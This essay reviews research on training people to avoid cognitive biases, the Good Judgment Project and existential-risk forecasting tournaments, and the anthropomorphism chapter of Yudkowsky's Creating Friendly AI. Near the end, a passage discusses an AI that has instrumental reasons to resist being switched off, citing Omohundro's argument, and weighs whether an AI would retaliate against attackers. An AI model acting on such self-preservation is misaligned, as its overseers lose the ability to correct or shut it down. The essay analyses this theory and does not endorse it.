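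The researchers tested nine of the biases on the day before training and again four weeks after it. Students improved only on statistical biases. On a combined score for four of these, students who had compared stories did better than students with no training. Those who had only heard the explanations did not differ significantly from either group. When the researchers looked at the four separately, they found significant improvement in only one, the tendency to trust small samples as much as large ones, which underlies the problem of the two hospitals. On this bias, the students who had compared stories also did better than those who had only heard the explanations. Students did not improve significantly on anchoring, framing, overconfidence, the sunk cost fallacy or the habit of judging decisions by their results.

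Even these positive results are fragile. The combined score was one of six outcomes, and its p-value of .02 is above the threshold of about .008 set by the usual correction for testing several outcomes. The result for small samples (p = .03) is weaker still. But the experiment could easily have missed real improvements. It measured most biases with one multiple-choice question under time pressure, and a comparison of final scores between groups of 50 and 54 people would usually detect only effects of about 0.55 standard deviations or more. The results rule out a large improvement across all nine biases, but not a modest one.

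After four weeks, 46% of the trained students said they had made at least one everyday decision differently because of the course. Among those who had compared stories about the statistical biases, 58% said so, compared with 32% of those who had only heard the biases explained. These answers depend on the students' memory and their wish to have gained something from three hours of work. The same is true of many of the reports from the Center's workshops.

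### Twelve articles out of fifty-two

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched four databases for experiments that tested retention or transfer. To count as a test of retention, a study had to measure bias at least two weeks after the training. For transfer, researchers had to observe what people did in a realistic situation unlike the training, without telling them it was a test. New questions of a familiar kind did not qualify, nor did asking people whether they had changed.

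The reviewers found 52 different articles and included twelve. Of the rest, 29 were not proper studies of reducing cognitive bias, six tested people only on problems close to those in the training, and five did not test retention or transfer. The twelve articles described 17 experiments. All of them measured retention, and most found some lasting improvement. Only one article, the study of the racing case, measured transfer by the reviewers' standard.

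Eleven of the twelve articles concerned games or videos, mostly from the programme that funded *Missing*, and they covered the same few biases. In several direct comparisons, the games worked better than videos. But in one experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, no game still outperformed the video after twelve weeks, and in another study a digital game worked no better than a slideshow. The video taught people the definitions of the biases better than the games did, which is further evidence that someone can know what a bias is without avoiding it.

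Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions. This fairly describes what they found, but it is not evidence that training fails. Their rules excluded broader studies of reasoning, such as research on statistics courses, and their search would have missed studies that used different terms for the same thing. They also suspect that researchers have left unsuccessful trials unpublished, in which case training would be less effective than it appears from the published trials.

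They are too hard on the one study of transfer. They correctly calculate the relative fall as 19%, but then treat it as the share of students who showed any transfer, and call that share low. They also suspect that the students only learned a trick for testing hypotheses and did not improve their underlying ability. That may be so, but a trick that people remember to use on an unfamiliar problem would still be worth teaching.

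### Software architects and risk analysts

*Debiasing architectural decision-making* (Borowa, Jarek and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 44 graduate students, in twelve teams, designed software systems before and after an hour-long workshop. The share of their statements that showed bias fell from 54% to 36%, but the number of instances of bias barely changed, from 558 to 552. The students had added good arguments without giving up the bad ones. The study had no control group, and the second design task differed from the first.

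The next experiment was better designed. For the main experiment in *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025) recruited eight pairs of students and eight pairs of working professionals. Each pair had built a system together. One member of each pair, chosen at random, attended a workshop of about an hour while the other took a break. The workshop taught participants to list several possible solutions and name at least one drawback and one risk of each. After another break, long enough for a meal, each person thought aloud about how to improve the system they had built. The researchers who classified the statements did not know who had attended the workshop.

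People who had not attended the workshop showed bias in 49.9% of their statements, compared with 23.1% for those who had. In 14 of the 16 pairs, the member who attended made a smaller share of biased statements. Anchoring and excessive optimism fell significantly. Confirmation bias also fell, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The total number of biased statements is a less reliable measure, because one talkative pair of professionals accounts for half the difference between the groups.

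Professionals showed more bias than students, perhaps because they were attached to systems they had spent years on and had to sell to customers. One said he would not consider splitting up part of the system, because he and a colleague had already defined it that way. If attachment is the cause, professional experience will not protect people from this kind of bias, and may make it worse.

The experiment shows that people can apply these techniques to their own work on the day they learn them, but it did not test whether they would remember them a month later or whether the resulting designs were better. The measure also favours the workshop, because the researchers recorded anchoring when someone proposed a solution without giving facts in its favour or mentioning alternatives. Anyone who followed the advice to list alternatives would automatically seem less anchored.

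In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied 71 analysts and 118 students of risk policy who took a 40-minute course in which they discussed the racing case as an exercise. The analysts had been assessing dangers to a European country, such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents, a job close to the one Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote about global risks. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, on questions about national risks and on other questions.

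The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even outside their own field, which the researchers had not expected. After the course, they still gave biased answers to at least a third of the questions on average. Everyone took the course, so practice on the tests may explain some of the improvement, as with the games. The participants' blind spots also shrank slightly, but the size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to how much confirmation bias he or she showed, and changes in the two were also unrelated.

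*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest summary of the evidence, combining 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. Briefly's *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* describes the average improvement as small but significant. Psychologists usually call an effect size of about 0.2 small, which would put the average trained student at about the 58th percentile of untrained students. A small effect fits the mixed results of the individual trials better than the claim in the University of Queensland's press release *Change my mind* (2025) that training can reverse erroneous thinking.

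According to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post by members of the team, games worked better than lectures, and courses on several biases worked better than courses on one. Good feedback worked well against overconfidence. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall average, because trials of games and trials of lectures may also differ in their students, tests and the biases they cover. In medicine, a review summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, similarly found that most attempts to reduce bias in health decisions were partly successful.

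### Noticing that the moment has come

Courses on bias usually tell people which bias a problem involves. For example, students learn about the sunk cost fallacy and then answer a question about a failing investment. At work, the manager of a failing project sees a tired team, an annoyed customer and a deadline, and has to notice without help that money already spent is influencing the decision. A manager who does not notice this will not use what the course taught, however well he or she learned it.

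The benefit of a debiasing technique depends partly on how often people recognise that they need it. Suppose a technique prevents an error in 60% of the cases in which a person uses it. In a test that makes the need for it obvious, it prevents about 60% of errors. If the person recognises only one occasion in five in daily life, it prevents 12% (0.2 × 0.6). Perfecting the technique would raise this only to 20%, while learning to recognise half of the occasions would raise it to 30% without any improvement in the technique.

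*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) reports an online experiment that tested people immediately after training, so they didn't have to remember it for long. Isler and Yilmaz divided 3,667 people among 18 conditions and gave them five problems with tempting wrong answers, including a version of the Linda problem. People in the control groups solved an average of 2.2 problems. Those who had just answered three practice questions, read explanations of the biases and written down what they had learned solved an average of 3.2 (d = 0.58). A shorter version of the training, without the explanations or the writing, had about half the effect.

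The trained participants also saw a line on every screen telling them to pause and reconsider their first answer, so they had less need to notice on their own when an answer might be biased. But a reminder alone achieves little. People whose screens told them to use reason or to consider their answer carefully did no better than the control groups, presumably because they did not know what to look for. People may need both the reminder and that knowledge, and outside the laboratory they usually have at most the knowledge.

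People miss chances to apply what they have learned because they remember examples by their subject rather than their logic. In a study that Aczel and colleagues describe, Fong and Nisbett taught people the value of large samples using problems from one of two subjects. People did equally well on both subjects immediately afterwards, but two weeks later they did better on the one they had studied. They seem to have remembered the rule mainly in connection with the problems used to teach it.

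The same thing happens to experts. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident on general knowledge questions. Doctors, like untrained patients, change their preference between treatments when they are shown the same results as death rates instead of survival rates. The bias blind spot makes the problem worse, because people who know a remedy but feel objective see no reason to use it.

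The Hungarian experiment had students compare stories because this might help them remember the rule separately from the subjects of the stories. Aczel and colleagues mention an earlier study in which management students learned principles of bargaining. Those who compared cases were nearly three times as likely to apply the principles in a negotiation as those who only read the cases.

In one puzzle, a company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to its owner, but only the owner knows its value. Suppose that value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the buyer offers $60. The owner will accept only if the company is worth less than $60 to him, so if he accepts, it is worth $30 on average. That makes it worth $45 to the buyer, who has paid $60. Any other offer above zero also loses money on average, because a buyer who pays x gets 1.5 × x/2, or three quarters of x, so it is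 best to offer nothing. Fewer than one person in ten works this out, because most people don't consider what they could infer from the owner's acceptance. People did better after comparing two other puzzles that weren't about buying companies.

### Changing the setting instead of the person

The alternative to training is to arrange the decision so that people don't have to notice their own bias. The physicians who did better on the mammography problem when they received counts of women needed no training in Bayes' theorem. Morewedge and colleagues give another example, fuel economy. Improving a car from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves more fuel than improving one from 34 to 50, though it seems to save less. Over 100 miles, the first car goes from 6.25 gallons to 5 and saves 1.25, while the second goes from 2.94 to 2 and saves 0.94. Buyers compare the savings more accurately when they see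 gallons per 100 miles.

Defaults can work even on people who don't think about the decision. University employees who were emailed a flu vaccination appointment that they could cancel were 36% more likely to get vaccinated than those who were emailed a link to book one. Rewards and penalties are less dependable. When Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, because the fine made lateness seem like a service they could pay for. Paying people can make them try harder, but it doesn't show them which mistake they are making. In the experiment by Isler and Yilmaz, payment for correct answers had an effect of only 0.18, less than a third of the effect of the longer training.

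Korteling and colleagues think that changing the setting is generally the more promising approach. They recommend checklists and premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and asks what went wrong. They reason that many biases come from the basic workings of the brain and are therefore easier to avoid than to unlearn. This may be right, but their review does not establish it, because it examined interventions for retention and transfer and did not compare training with checklists or defaults on the same decisions.

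A default improves only the decision it is set for, and whoever sets it must already know which choice is better. Training could in principle help with decisions that nobody foresaw, so the weak evidence for transfer is disappointing. Checklists fall in between, because they prescribe questions but leave the answers open. The three techniques from the software workshop could go on a form that architects fill in for every major decision, so that nobody would have to remember them.

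Defaults can't help with forecasts about superintelligence, because nobody knows the right answer. A group could still require its members to estimate each step of a scenario separately, or to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Members would have to agree to such a procedure and keep to it, and experience elsewhere is not encouraging. Aczel and colleagues cite reviews that found organisations change little after introducing decision aids, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues report that few risk analysts use any technique to reduce bias.

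## Probability training in a forecasting tournament

The agency that paid for *Missing* also sponsored a tournament for forecasting world events, which let psychologists test training on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Five university-based teams entered in 2011. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania. It ran until 2015 and randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not.

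US intelligence agencies supplied between 100 and 150 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012 and whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed, which took 102 days on average. The first year began with 2,246 forecasters, all with at least a bachelor's degree and most of them American men. They received the same payment regardless of accuracy, and the only reward for a good record was a place on a leader board.

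### Scoring a forecast

The project used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and therefore a 10% chance of not happening:

- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
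- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Lower Brier scores are better. In the two-sided form, a perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. The one-sided form counts only the error on the event itself, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One-sided scores run from 0 to 1 and, on yes-or-no questions, are half the two-sided scores. The project kept the two-sided form because some of its questions had three or more possible answers.

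Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score under this rule. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.42 if they report 70%, 0.50 if they report 90%, and 0.60 if they report 100%. The project also averaged scores over every day a question was open. If a forecaster says 60% for the first 30 days of a 100-day question and 90% for the rest, and the event happens, the score is (30 × 0.32 + 70 × 0.02)/100 = 0.11. Forecasters therefore benefit from being right early and revising promptly.

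Good calibration alone does not earn a good score. Suppose that three of ten events will happen. A forecaster who gives each of them 30% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.42. Another gives 60% to five events, including the three that happen, and 0% to the other five. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores a better 0.24, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters call this skill resolution.

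### What the training taught

The training took about 45 minutes in the first year and never more than an hour. It taught people to:

- start from a base rate, by asking how often similar events have happened in the past;
- average several estimates, such as polls, statistical models and the views of expert panels;
- revise a forecast by as much as the new evidence justifies;
- check for overconfidence, confirmation bias and other common errors.

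In the first year, a different group learned to imagine a wider range of scenarios and question their assumptions, much as intelligence analysts already did.

A question from September 2011 illustrates the use of base rates. It asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, roughly the rate of such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. If these events occur at a steady rate, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 4% when only twenty days remain. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of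 untrained people working alone. Researchers need many questions to judge a method, because a sound one can do badly on a single question.

### How much the training helped

Over all the questions, trained people did better. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, compared people who worked alone, with and without probability training, in each of the four seasons:

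| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each person chose, the effect sizes are about 0.3 to 0.6. That is a good result for an hour of training, and better than most trials of bias training achieved. Trained forecasters did not simply work harder. In the last season, they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their forecasts, compared with 4.1 for untrained forecasters, a difference that was not significant.

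Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions, which could have exaggerated the training's benefit. In the first season, 152 untrained people passed this threshold but only 119 people with probability training did, although the two groups had probably started at about the same size. If the training led less committed people to drop out, those who remained would have scored better even if the training hadn't improved their forecasts. But Mellers and colleagues also found a significant benefit in the first season when they analysed nearly everyone, so selective dropout cannot explain the whole result.

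The benefit of one training session lasted through a season of eight to ten months, much longer than the eight weeks that researchers followed players of *Missing*. Mellers and colleagues found this in both seasons they studied. However, forecasters could reopen the lessons at any time, and the project revised its training every year, so the four seasons do not show that the benefit of an hour's training lasts four years.

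Every question in the tournament asked for a probability, so participants didn't have to recognize on their own when to think about base rates. The result is good evidence that people can apply these lessons to new questions of a familiar kind, but it provides little evidence about whether they apply them in a meeting at work.

It is less clear which lesson helped most. In the final season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in their explanations. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past events were the most accurate, but only 580 of 6,714 explanations cited such a comparison. Using the lessons about political leaders and institutions was not linked to greater accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and they may have used past events when good comparisons were easy to find.

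### Teams, practice and superforecasters

Training was only one part of the winning entry, and not the largest. These are average scores from the second season, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
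| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Midway through the time a question was open, working in a team lowered an untrained person's score by 0.07, while training lowered a lone forecaster's by 0.03. Teams had up to 15 members, who shared news articles and criticised one another's reasons on a website. They also had lessons in how to do this well, so part of the team effect comes from teaching. In the first season, some people worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They did better than people who worked alone without seeing them and worse than teams, which suggests that seeing others' forecasts helps and that discussion helps further.

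The effect of practice is harder to isolate because the project did not assign practice at random. Chang and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. This may be because revising improves a forecast, or because keen and well-informed people revise more often. Taking part in an earlier season did not by itself significantly improve scores.

The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters in the first season. For the second season, the project put 60 of them into five elite teams. If their success had been largely luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. For example, if half of the variation in first-season scores came from luck, people who finished two standard deviations better than average would have finished only about one better the next season, on average. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating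 superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the superforecasters did not fall back at all, two years in a row. In the first week of a question, they were already about as accurate as forecasters working alone were in the last week.

Skill must explain much of this, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of selecting top performers from the effect of what followed, because the project did not leave a similar group of top performers working alone. Superforecasters had better colleagues as well as more talent, and they put in far more effort, averaging 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also reports that the best forecasters reasoned better from patterns, knew more about politics, were more open-minded, and treated forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice.

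In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's victory over the simple average of the crowd partly to better ways of combining forecasts. One method moved the group's average further from 50%. This can help because a simple average can understate the combined strength of independent evidence. For example, if two people start at even odds and each reaches 70% using independent evidence, each has evidence worth odds of 7 to 3. Together, their evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%.

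### Why feedback may explain the success

Mellers and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found good calibration among weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people betting on horse races. All of them repeatedly get quick, clear feedback on whether they were right. The tournament offered similar feedback. A forecaster who gave Berlusconi a 10% chance of leaving office found out within months whether he did, and received a score for the forecast.

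This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because both trained and untrained people could see their scores. If feedback alone were enough, people who returned for another season should have outperformed newcomers, but they did not do so significantly. Feedback may mainly help people who have a method to adjust. Even with feedback, forecasters were clearly overconfident. When they called an outcome certain in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

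Part of the project's success was identifying superforecasters, which required a large number of questions whose outcomes were already known. A teacher can explain base rates to people who forecast the arrival of superintelligence, but there is no record of resolved forecasts about superintelligence from which to pick the best forecasters.

### The existential-risk tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, tried to get round this by relying on forecasters' records on short-term questions. Its tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together superforecasters with such records and experts on threats to humanity, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century.

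By 2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. On four questions about three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts had given 24.6%. The olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities earn 1.91 and 1.67, close to the worst possible score of 2.

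Across the 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 a kilogram for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about hydrogen but less accurate about AI. A habit of starting from what usually happens would produce this pattern, although the tournament did not test whether that was the cause. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

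Participants' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to catastrophe by 2100, so the institute could not use it, as it had hoped, to judge whose views about the distant future deserved the most trust. The lack of correlation may be because the two kinds of forecast require different skills, or because 38 questions are too few to rank people who were all fairly good. The next batch of questions closes in 2030.

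### What forecasters expected in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a considerably lower threshold than superintelligence. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

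In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Reports of these dates can easily omit the assumption that agreement will happen at all. The experts' median answers put an 80% chance on agreement ever happening and, if it does, a 50% chance on it happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. An expert who held all these views would give agreement a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so their estimate would reach 50% sometime between those years. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

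The question also concerns what the panel will believe, which may differ from what machines can do. Readers had already objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute presented an earlier question of this type. A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for correcting its report and credited titotal, who also criticised the falling-apple claim, with explaining the error.

Nobody can score these dates yet, but the panel's short-term forecasts have begun to look too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is "substantially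 underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them.

The spring 2026 survey had the same problem. It asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

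These misses give some reason to suspect that 2047 and 2050 are too late, but they do not show by how much. The misses are not independent, since faster progress in language models than people expected could explain them all. A programming test also covers only a small part of what the institute's definition requires. Panel members who are wrong about next year's test scores could still be right about how long it takes to get from high scores to a machine that can do every office job.

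Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do. They expect AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. When asked in 2025 and again in 2026 how much AI will have changed society by 2040, they raised their estimates more than the experts did. The training recommends this kind of revision when evidence goes against a forecast, but it is too early to say whether they have revised their estimates enough.

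Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so at least one of the forecasts can never be scored. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.02 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0008, and a difference that small on one question cannot show who reasoned better.

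AI systems have recently caught up with people on questions that can be scored. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one won a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in September 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of the ten best AI systems, by a margin that could easily be chance. Developers can train an AI forecaster on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, letting it predict the outcome, and correcting it immediately. The AI gets feedback much faster than a person can, but only about events that have already happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that success on ordinary questions may not extend to other kinds. AI systems did significantly worse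 when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. Most questions about the effects of advanced AI are conditional.

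## Creating Friendly AI: removing human assumptions from predictions about machines

Nobody can yet check whether a forecast of what a superintelligence would want is accurate, but people can still look for mistakes in its assumptions. Yudkowsky (2001) tried this in the fourth chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length text on how to build an AI that would benefit people.

*Creating Friendly AI* begins with how people understand each other. Humans evolved automatic assumptions about other minds, and for most of their history the only intelligent minds they met were human. Assumptions that worked only for humans therefore did no harm, and people never learned where they would fail. As the paper puts it, "our instincts sadly have no built-in delimiters." People also find reasons to defend these assumptions. Someone who thinks romantic love is the meaning of life, for example,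 will quickly find arguments that every AI must fall in love. The paper observes that almost everyone agrees in general that an AI would be alien, but is then shocked by any particular way in which it might be.

### When people see minds in things

Psychologists had shown long before how readily people do this. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people. In one student's account, a man goes to meet a girl, finds that she has brought another man, and fights him.

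The students knew they were watching shapes, so the experiment shows how people describe movement rather than what they believe about triangles. It still supports Yudkowsky's claim, because very little in the film resembled a person.

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphise a thing more when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and they know little about the thing itself, when they badly want to explain or predict what it will do, and when they are lonely. Waytz and others later found that people whose computers broke down more often were more likely to say that the machines seemed to have minds of their own. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people look for a mind when something behaves unpredictably.

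If this theory is right, the instinct to anthropomorphize weakens when people know how a thing works. But nobody knows how a superintelligence would work, and people who fear it have a strong desire to predict it, so they are very likely to anthropomorphize it.

### A punch on the nose

Yudkowsky's main example is a person who walks up to an AI and punches it on the nose. In a punched human, adrenaline rises and the hands form fists before any thought takes place. An AI without these reflexes would only notice that something bad had happened and consider how to prevent it from happening again. Yudkowsky sets out the events that led to the damage:

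1. The attacker has some motive that the AI does not know.
2. Because of this motive, she wants to damage the AI.
3. She decides to punch it.
4. She aims at the place where its nose is.
5. Her fist travels to that place, and the nose is still there.
6. The fist hits the nose.
7. The AI suffers damage.

An AI that knew nothing about people would see only the end of this chain and decide not to stand there next time. A more experienced one would realise that the attacker meant to hit it and that her fist would follow it to a new position. It could then try to prevent the collision in some other way, such as by dodging faster, stopping her from deciding to punch, or removing her original motive. Yudkowsky imagines it politely asking her to adjust her goals so that she no longer wants it to be punched.

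Hitting back does not interrupt the chain. It injures a human, which does not in itself protect the AI's nose. Yudkowsky compares it to changing your shirt when you hear a fire alarm.

To discover what retaliation is for, the AI would have to work out several things that people take for granted. One is that the attacker was aiming at the AI itself. Suppose an AI that controls a city's traffic needs 512 gigabytes of memory, and a man who hates machines removes one gigabyte. The AI can see that it will now predict traffic less well, but it has no obvious reason to conclude that the man hates the AI rather than its memory chips or the city's traffic. It might learn what an enemy is from games such as chess, in which each player wants to prevent whatever the other wants. It would also have to learn that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, which is true only of attackers who think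 about the consequences.

Even then, retaliation might be a mistake. Onlookers who would forgive a man for returning a punch might demand that a machine be destroyed for doing the same. Yudkowsky suggests that one of the programmers could punch the attacker instead, which would deter people equally well.

An AI might still hit back if it calculated that doing so would help, but it would feel no need to, and it would stop when the reason no longer applied. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allows that a fairly stupid AI might copy the idea of punching back from human literature, but adds that it might just as well strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse her of not loving it. His example is therefore about a mind that starts without human habits, which may not describe systems trained on human text.

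### Why the machine would not give itself the instinct

People often told Yudkowsky that if retaliation is useful, an AI would make it automatic to save time. He replied that this would save an AI very little time. Human nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, so a person who stops to reason during a fight loses time. A computer processor in 2001 performed two billion steps a second and could repeat the same reasoning almost without delay.

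A reflex also has a cost, because it sometimes operates when it should not. Let s be the value of the time it saves on each occasion, p the chance that it operates wrongly, and c the cost when it does. The reflex is worth having only if

s > p × c

Suppose the reflex is wrong one time in twenty and each error loses 20 units, so that the expected loss, p × c, is 1. The reflex is worthwhile for a person who would lose 10 units by stopping to think, but not for a machine that would lose only 0.01.

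The machine would also judge these drawbacks by its existing goals. An AI that wants to reduce traffic jams would count every time automatic retaliation made them worse, and would prefer to retaliate only as a means to its goal. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would *choose* to become vengeful, but it does not cover a machine that acquires a reflex without choosing it, for example because its makers reward fast reactions during training.

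### Selfishness and friendship

Yudkowsky makes the same argument about selfishness. Evolution acted mainly on individuals, so human goals centre on the person who has them. An AI's goals need not centre on itself. He imagines pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what is behind it. Such an AI might look after its own parts as a person looks after a useful computer, without valuing them for their own sake. He thinks it differs from a saint who has overcome selfishness, because it never had any.

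Any mind that lives among rough equals has reason to get along with those who can help or hurt it. Yudkowsky says this applies even to an AI whose only aim is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. For such an AI, cooperation would be an instrumental goal, one pursued because it serves another goal. Human friends also stay loyal when loyalty no longer benefits them. Yudkowsky suggests that this loyalty evolved because people prefer loyal allies and can often recognise them. Without another source of loyalty, a machine would have no reason to stay friendly once people could neither help nor harm it.

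In *Thinking About the Future*, Anissimov and Mijic presented this argument to readers of the magazine *GOOD*. They had often heard that people should treat AIs well so that AIs will treat people well in return, and they thought this assumed that AIs would have human psychology. They made the same objection to the opposite fear, that power must corrupt an AI as it corrupts people.

Instrumental goals make the argument that an AI need not be selfish less reassuring. A traffic-control AI cannot reduce traffic jams once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it cares nothing for itself. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. This behavior could look much like selfishness.

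### Why people believe flattering things about themselves

One part of the chapter connects the study of human bias with predicting AI. Yudkowsky asks why people honestly overrate themselves, and answers with a story about four equally able people who want to lead a tribe.

One openly says she wants the privileges. Another wants to serve the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else. A third secretly wants the privileges and falsely claims she expects to do better than the others. The last wants to serve the tribe and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than the others.

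A candidate who asks for privileges gives nobody a reason to support her. A modest candidate has nothing special to promise, and a liar's neighbours may catch her. A candidate who is honestly mistaken about himself can make splendid promises without lying, so he wins. If such contests happened often enough, evolution would favour people who unknowingly overrate their own ability and the purity of their motives.

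This could also explain the bias blind spot. A person who knew he was exaggerating would be lying, and other people might notice, so the bias works only if he is unaware of it.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In a 2019 experiment, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele told some people that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on a test. They became more confident that they had done well, and the more confident people were more persuasive. However, the theory also requires people to be good at catching liars. When Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many experiments in 2006, they found that people told lies from truths only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Members of a tribe who had known one another for years may have done better than strangers in a laboratory.

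If the theory is right, an AI would develop this bias only under similar conditions. Yudkowsky says it must compete and cooperate with others, be able to lie to them or tell the truth, and show outward signs of its real beliefs that are hard to fake, as a human face does. Without such a history, he argues, an AI is as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole as in favour of itself. He qualifies this slightly because a fault inside a machine is more likely to affect the machine's own parts than a tadpole.

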